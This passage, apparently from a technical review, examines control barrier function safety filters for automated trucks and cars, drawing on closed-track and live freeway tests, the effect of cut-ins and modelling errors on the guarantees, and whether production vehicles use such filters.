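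A smaller ε also makes the truck keep a longer distance when nothing is wrong. With both vehicles at 16 m/s, g is −1.58 seconds, and a filter with ε = 0.8 s³/m allows 2 m/s² less acceleration than the original filter, however far away the other vehicle is. In the experiments, this roughly doubled the following distance, from 25 m to 50 m. Alan and colleagues therefore made the extra braking increase as the truck gets closer, with ε = ε₀ e^(λh). For ε₀ = 0.5 s³/m and λ = 0.4 per metre, it is 0.3 m/s² at h = 5.9 m, where the test starts, and 3.2 m/s² at h = 0.

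They ran each combination of ε₀ and λ three times and assumed a disturbance of up to 4.5 m/s². The table shows six of the nine combinations.

| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (per metre) | Guaranteed minimum of h | Measured minimum of h | Extra following distance at 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | +22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | +1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | +0.8 m | 4.3 m |
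| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | +0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

With a constant ε, the guarantee is almost meaningless. A variable ε gives a much stronger guarantee at about the same following distance, and the truck stayed in the original safe set in two of the three cases shown. The last row has the strongest guarantee but the worst measured result. A larger λ reduces the margin while h is positive, so the truck brakes later, and increases it once h is negative.

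None of these guarantees rules out contact. The safe distance between stopped vehicles is 2 m, so they touch at h = −2 m, and even the best guarantee allows h to fall to −3.8 m. Increasing the standstill distance in the barrier from 2 m to about 4.5 m would make the guarantee in the fifth row sufficient to rule out contact, and would lengthen every other following distance by 2.5 m. In the experiments, h never fell below −1.3 m because the actual disturbance was less harmful than the worst case assumed in the proof.

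The bound of 4.5 m/s² comes from measurements of one truck without a trailer during one braking manoeuvre. A heavy trailer or a wet road could increase the difference between commanded and actual braking, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

*Integrating safety with performance in connected automated truck control* (Alan, He and colleagues, 2024) combined a barrier-based cruise controller with one that plans ahead to save energy. On a closed track, the truck drove safely and used up to 18 per cent less energy. In later tests on a public highway, the saving was at most 4.3 per cent.

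## Tests in live freeway traffic

Drivers on a freeway often pull into the gap between two vehicles, which could not happen on the test tracks, where the vehicle ahead was a recording or an imitation of one. A group at Vanderbilt University in Nashville has measured how well the time-gap barrier h = D − τv works in freeway traffic.

### A cruise control that ignores other cars

*Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle* (Gunter, Nice and colleagues, 2022) describes tests with a 2021 Toyota RAV4. The car's computers exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. A small device on this network intercepted the factory cruise control's acceleration commands and replaced them with commands from the researchers' program, which ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The car's electronics then turned each command into throttle or braking,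 a step that the filter's model leaves out.

The nominal controller held the driver's set speed and received no information about the car ahead, so on its own it would have hit any slower vehicle. This made it easy to tell which reactions came from the filter. With one control input and one constraint, the quadratic program takes the smaller of the nominal acceleration and the upper limit set by the time-gap barrier.

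Gunter and colleagues set τ to 2 seconds, following the two-second rule taught to drivers, and k to 0.1 per second, partly for comfort. The controller and the filter each ran 20 times a second.

They drove in and around Nashville, mostly on freeways, in December 2021 and January 2022, with a trained driver ready to take over. They collected 1.9 hours of data with both the controller and the filter active, and divided it into 106 car-following episodes. An episode begins when a vehicle appears ahead, by changing lanes or by coming within the radar's 250 m range, and ends when that vehicle leaves or another cuts in closer. In 55 episodes the gap was already too short at the start, which Gunter and colleagues attribute to cut-ins. That is about one cut-in every two minutes.

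### What a cut-in does to the guarantee

The barrier value depends on whichever vehicle is directly ahead. Suppose the example car travels at 25 m/s, 50 m behind another, so that h = 0 with the two-second gap. If a third car pulls in 20 m ahead, h instantly drops to −30 m, and no command or choice of gain could have prevented this.

The proof of forward invariance assumes that h starts non-negative and changes continuously, and a cut-in breaks both assumptions. After a cut-in, the controller guarantees only that the amount by which h falls below zero shrinks at a rate set by the gain.

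In the tests, the car returned to a safe gap after every cut-in. Gunter and colleagues give no recovery times, but the gain gives an estimate for recoveries that the filter controls. At a gain of 0.1 per second, the shortfall halves every 7 seconds, so 30 m becomes 11 m after 10 seconds and 3 m after 23. The barrier condition alone never quite eliminates the shortfall. If the merging car is faster, recovery can be quicker and needs no braking. A car that merges 20 m ahead at 29 m/s pulls away at 4 m/s, and the shortfall is gone in under 8 seconds. In one of the two recoveries that the researchers plot, the merging car was faster and the filter stayed inactive throughout.

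A slow recovery is comfortable but can fail to prevent a crash. The table applies the 2022 settings to the example car at 25 m/s, assuming the merging car holds its speed and the brakes respond immediately.

| Merging car | h just after the cut-in | First braking command | Closest gap with the filter | Closest gap with full braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m ahead, 25 m/s | −30 m | 1.5 m/s² | 20 m | 20 m |
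| 20 m ahead, 20 m/s | −30 m | 4.0 m/s² | 15.7 m | 18.4 m |
| 12 m ahead, 13 m/s | −38 m | 7.9 m/s² | collision after 1.8 s | 3.0 m |

In the last row, the filter starts with almost full braking but eases off to 4.7 m/s² after one second, because the permitted acceleration rises as the closing speed falls. The car hits the other car at about 3 m/s, even though h increased and the barrier condition held throughout.

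Gunter and Work (2022), in *Safe driving with control barrier functions in mixed autonomy traffic*, show that the time-gap barrier cannot guarantee collision avoidance after a cut-in. They add a second, higher-order barrier that keeps the distance positive, and switch between the two. In their analysis, this prevents the collision and restores the time gap afterwards. For the last row of the table, a second-order barrier on the distance, with both gains at 1.7 per second, would avoid contact and require at most 8.1 m/s² of deceleration, which is about as much as the brakes can deliver.

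In *Graceful Vehicle Collision Avoidance using a Second-Order Nonlinear Barrier Constraint*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2025) simulate a harsher case, in which a vehicle moving at 10 m/s cuts in 10 m ahead of a car moving at 30 m/s. The car's filter, with a gain of 0.5 per second, first commands braking at 23 m/s², but the cars still collide. Constant braking at 20 m/s² would have been just enough to avoid the collision. Their alternative barrier is the ratio of the actual distance to the required one, and its condition tightens without limit as the cars approach contact. It prevents the collision in simulation, but its first braking command would be about 560 m/s². With real brakes, the car needs 25 m to lose 20 m/s, so no filter could have prevented the collision from 10 m away. A second version includes a braking limit and softens the barrier condition.

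Designers can also set the recovery time in advance. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026) starts from simulated roundabouts, where cars often enter a new segment already violating the merging constraint. The designer draws a curve from the current negative value of h up to zero at a chosen time, and the filter makes h follow it. In the first row of the table, a straight line over 15 seconds would require braking at no more than 1 m/s² and would restore the full gap. The ordinary filter brakes at up to 1.5 m/s² and is still 6.7 m short at that point. Because the curve controls h rather than the distance, a separate safeguard is still needed for a slow car that merges close ahead.

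### Violations without a cut-in

Gunter and colleagues also found violations in episodes that began with a safe gap, and in others after the filter had restored it. The proof rules out both kinds of violation if the model is exact. The shortest time gap was 1.17 seconds instead of the required 2, and the largest shortfall in distance was 8.7 m. If both extremes come from the same moment, the car was travelling at about 10 m/s, about 12 m behind the car ahead.

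They attribute these violations to errors and delays in the sensors and in the car's response to commands, and to disturbances such as changes in road slope. The low gain makes the filter sensitive to all of them. If the car's actual acceleration is always higher than the commanded one by w, then ḣ = −k h − τw at the limit, and h settles at −τw/k. With the 2022 settings this is −20w, so an error of 0.44 m/s² produces a shortfall of 8.7 m. A downhill slope of 4.5 per cent causes an error of this size if the car's electronics do not compensate for it. Raising the gain to 1 per second would cut the shortfall to a tenth, but the car would brake later and harder. The robust margin that Alan and colleagues added for their truck addresses the same problem.

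The same radar supplied the filter's input and the data used to evaluate the result. If it consistently overestimated the distance by 1 m, the car would follow 1 m too closely and the error would not appear in the recorded values of h.

A better model of the car helps less than one might expect. Link Lab's *George Gunter* describes follow-up work in which the researchers fitted a model with delayed acceleration to the recorded data. It was more accurate than the original, which assumes that the car accelerates as commanded at once. But if the acceleration approaches the command u with a lag ξ, so that ȧ = (u − a)/ξ, the command no longer appears in the first derivative of the time-gap barrier. The second derivative is

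ḧ = a_L − a − τ(u − a)/ξ

which contains a_L, the acceleration of the car ahead. The radar measures distance and relative speed, so the filter has to estimate a_L from changes in a noisy signal. The designer exchanges a modelling error for an estimation error, and which of the two is smaller depends on the car and its sensors.

### Congested traffic in 2025

A second study, *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?* (Gunter, Nice and colleagues, 2025), looked at congestion, where traffic repeatedly speeds up and slows down. The researchers collected 1.17 hours of car-following data on a freeway and checked three properties separately.

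- Forward invariance did not hold strictly. In episodes that began with a safe gap, the shortfall reached 3.4 m at worst, and 90 per cent of the violations were smaller than 2 m.
- Recovery did not hold strictly either. When a merging car had left the gap more than 5 m too short, the car was on its way back to the safe set more than 98 per cent of the time.
- The car never came close to a collision. The smallest distance to the vehicle ahead was 11.7 m.

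Small shortfalls are the hardest to correct. With the 2022 settings and equal speeds, a shortfall of 2 m calls for braking at 0.1 m/s², which errors in the car's response can easily cancel. Gunter and colleagues suspect this kind of error, because the car may have braked less strongly than the filter commanded.

The worst shortfall is less than half that of 2022, but this does not show that the filter had improved, because the earlier tests included faster traffic and other kinds of road. Gunter's dissertation, *Formal Safety and Cyber-Security in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2025), concludes that barrier functions do not provide formal safety in the real world but can supervise controllers that would otherwise be unsafe.

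The data support the second half of this conclusion only for ordinary driving. No collision occurred in about three hours, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below roughly one an hour, a very weak bound for a car. The driver in the 2022 tests was also told to take over in difficult conditions, so the recordings may lack the most dangerous moments. Both studies dealt with distance to the car ahead and did not test a lane-edge barrier or a two-dimensional collision barrier. *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller* (Gunter, Bunting and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's later deployment of a controller trained by reinforcement learning under a barrier filter.

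### Other drives on public roads

Two more road tests used filters of this type but were not designed to measure the barrier. In *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment* (2024), Nice, Gunter and colleagues drove two RAV4s through the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The nominal controller followed the variable speed limits on overhead signs unless the surrounding traffic was much faster. The filter controlled the cars 59.4 per cent of the time.

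Their barrier requires 15 m in addition to the two-second gap. The 2022 barrier has no such constant and allows the distance to shrink to zero as the car stops, so a shortfall of 8.7 m at walking pace would mean a collision. With the extra 15 m, the same shortfall would leave 6.3 m even at a standstill.

The time-gap barrier concerns only the car ahead, so it does not prevent an automated car from driving too slowly. Traffic on this road often ran more than 10 mph (16 km/h) above the posted limit, and an automated car that obeyed the limit would have been a hazard to the drivers behind it. Nice and colleagues therefore addressed this danger in the nominal controller.

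The other test comes from the University of Michigan group that had run truck experiments on a closed track. In *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks*, Alan, He and colleagues (2022) drove a truck without a trailer on Interstate 75 while a human steered. The computer applied the lowest of three accelerations, one from an energy-saving cruise controller and two from distance-keeping controllers, one using radar and the other using radio messages from a vehicle ahead. In the published run of just under ten minutes, the distance-keeping controllers took over three times, once because of an ordinary driver's car. Several vehicles cut in, and the truck did not need to brake for those moving faster than it was.

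This filter takes its structure from barrier theory, but for distance keeping Alan and colleagues used cruise controllers that had already proved safe in experiments. The run shows that switching between these controllers works in traffic. Because they never fixed a formula for the safe distance, there is no barrier value to check for violations.

### Production vehicles

A search found no documented use of barrier filters in production cars or trucks, but some may use them, since manufacturers seldom publish their control software. The truck on Interstate 75 carried a commercial unit from the truck maker Navistar that plans an energy-saving speed over hills using a confidential algorithm. The unit was part of the nominal controller, and the researchers developed the filter themselves.

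Limited computing power is unlikely to keep barrier filters out of production vehicles. According to *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, limited onboard computers make it hard to use predictive controllers in these vehicles, but barrier filters need much less computation. The Vanderbilt filter ran on a Raspberry Pi, and the hardware added for the rush-hour tests cost less than $500 per car, excluding a mobile phone.

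For car following, the filter may also offer manufacturers little that is new. It caps acceleration at a weighted sum of the relative speed and the gap error, much like an ordinary adaptive cruise control, and Nice and colleagues compare their filter mode to the factory system. A production car could therefore contain nearly the same formula without anyone calling it a barrier function. The theory adds a proof that the formula keeps the gap under certain assumptions, but those assumptions failed every few minutes on the freeway.
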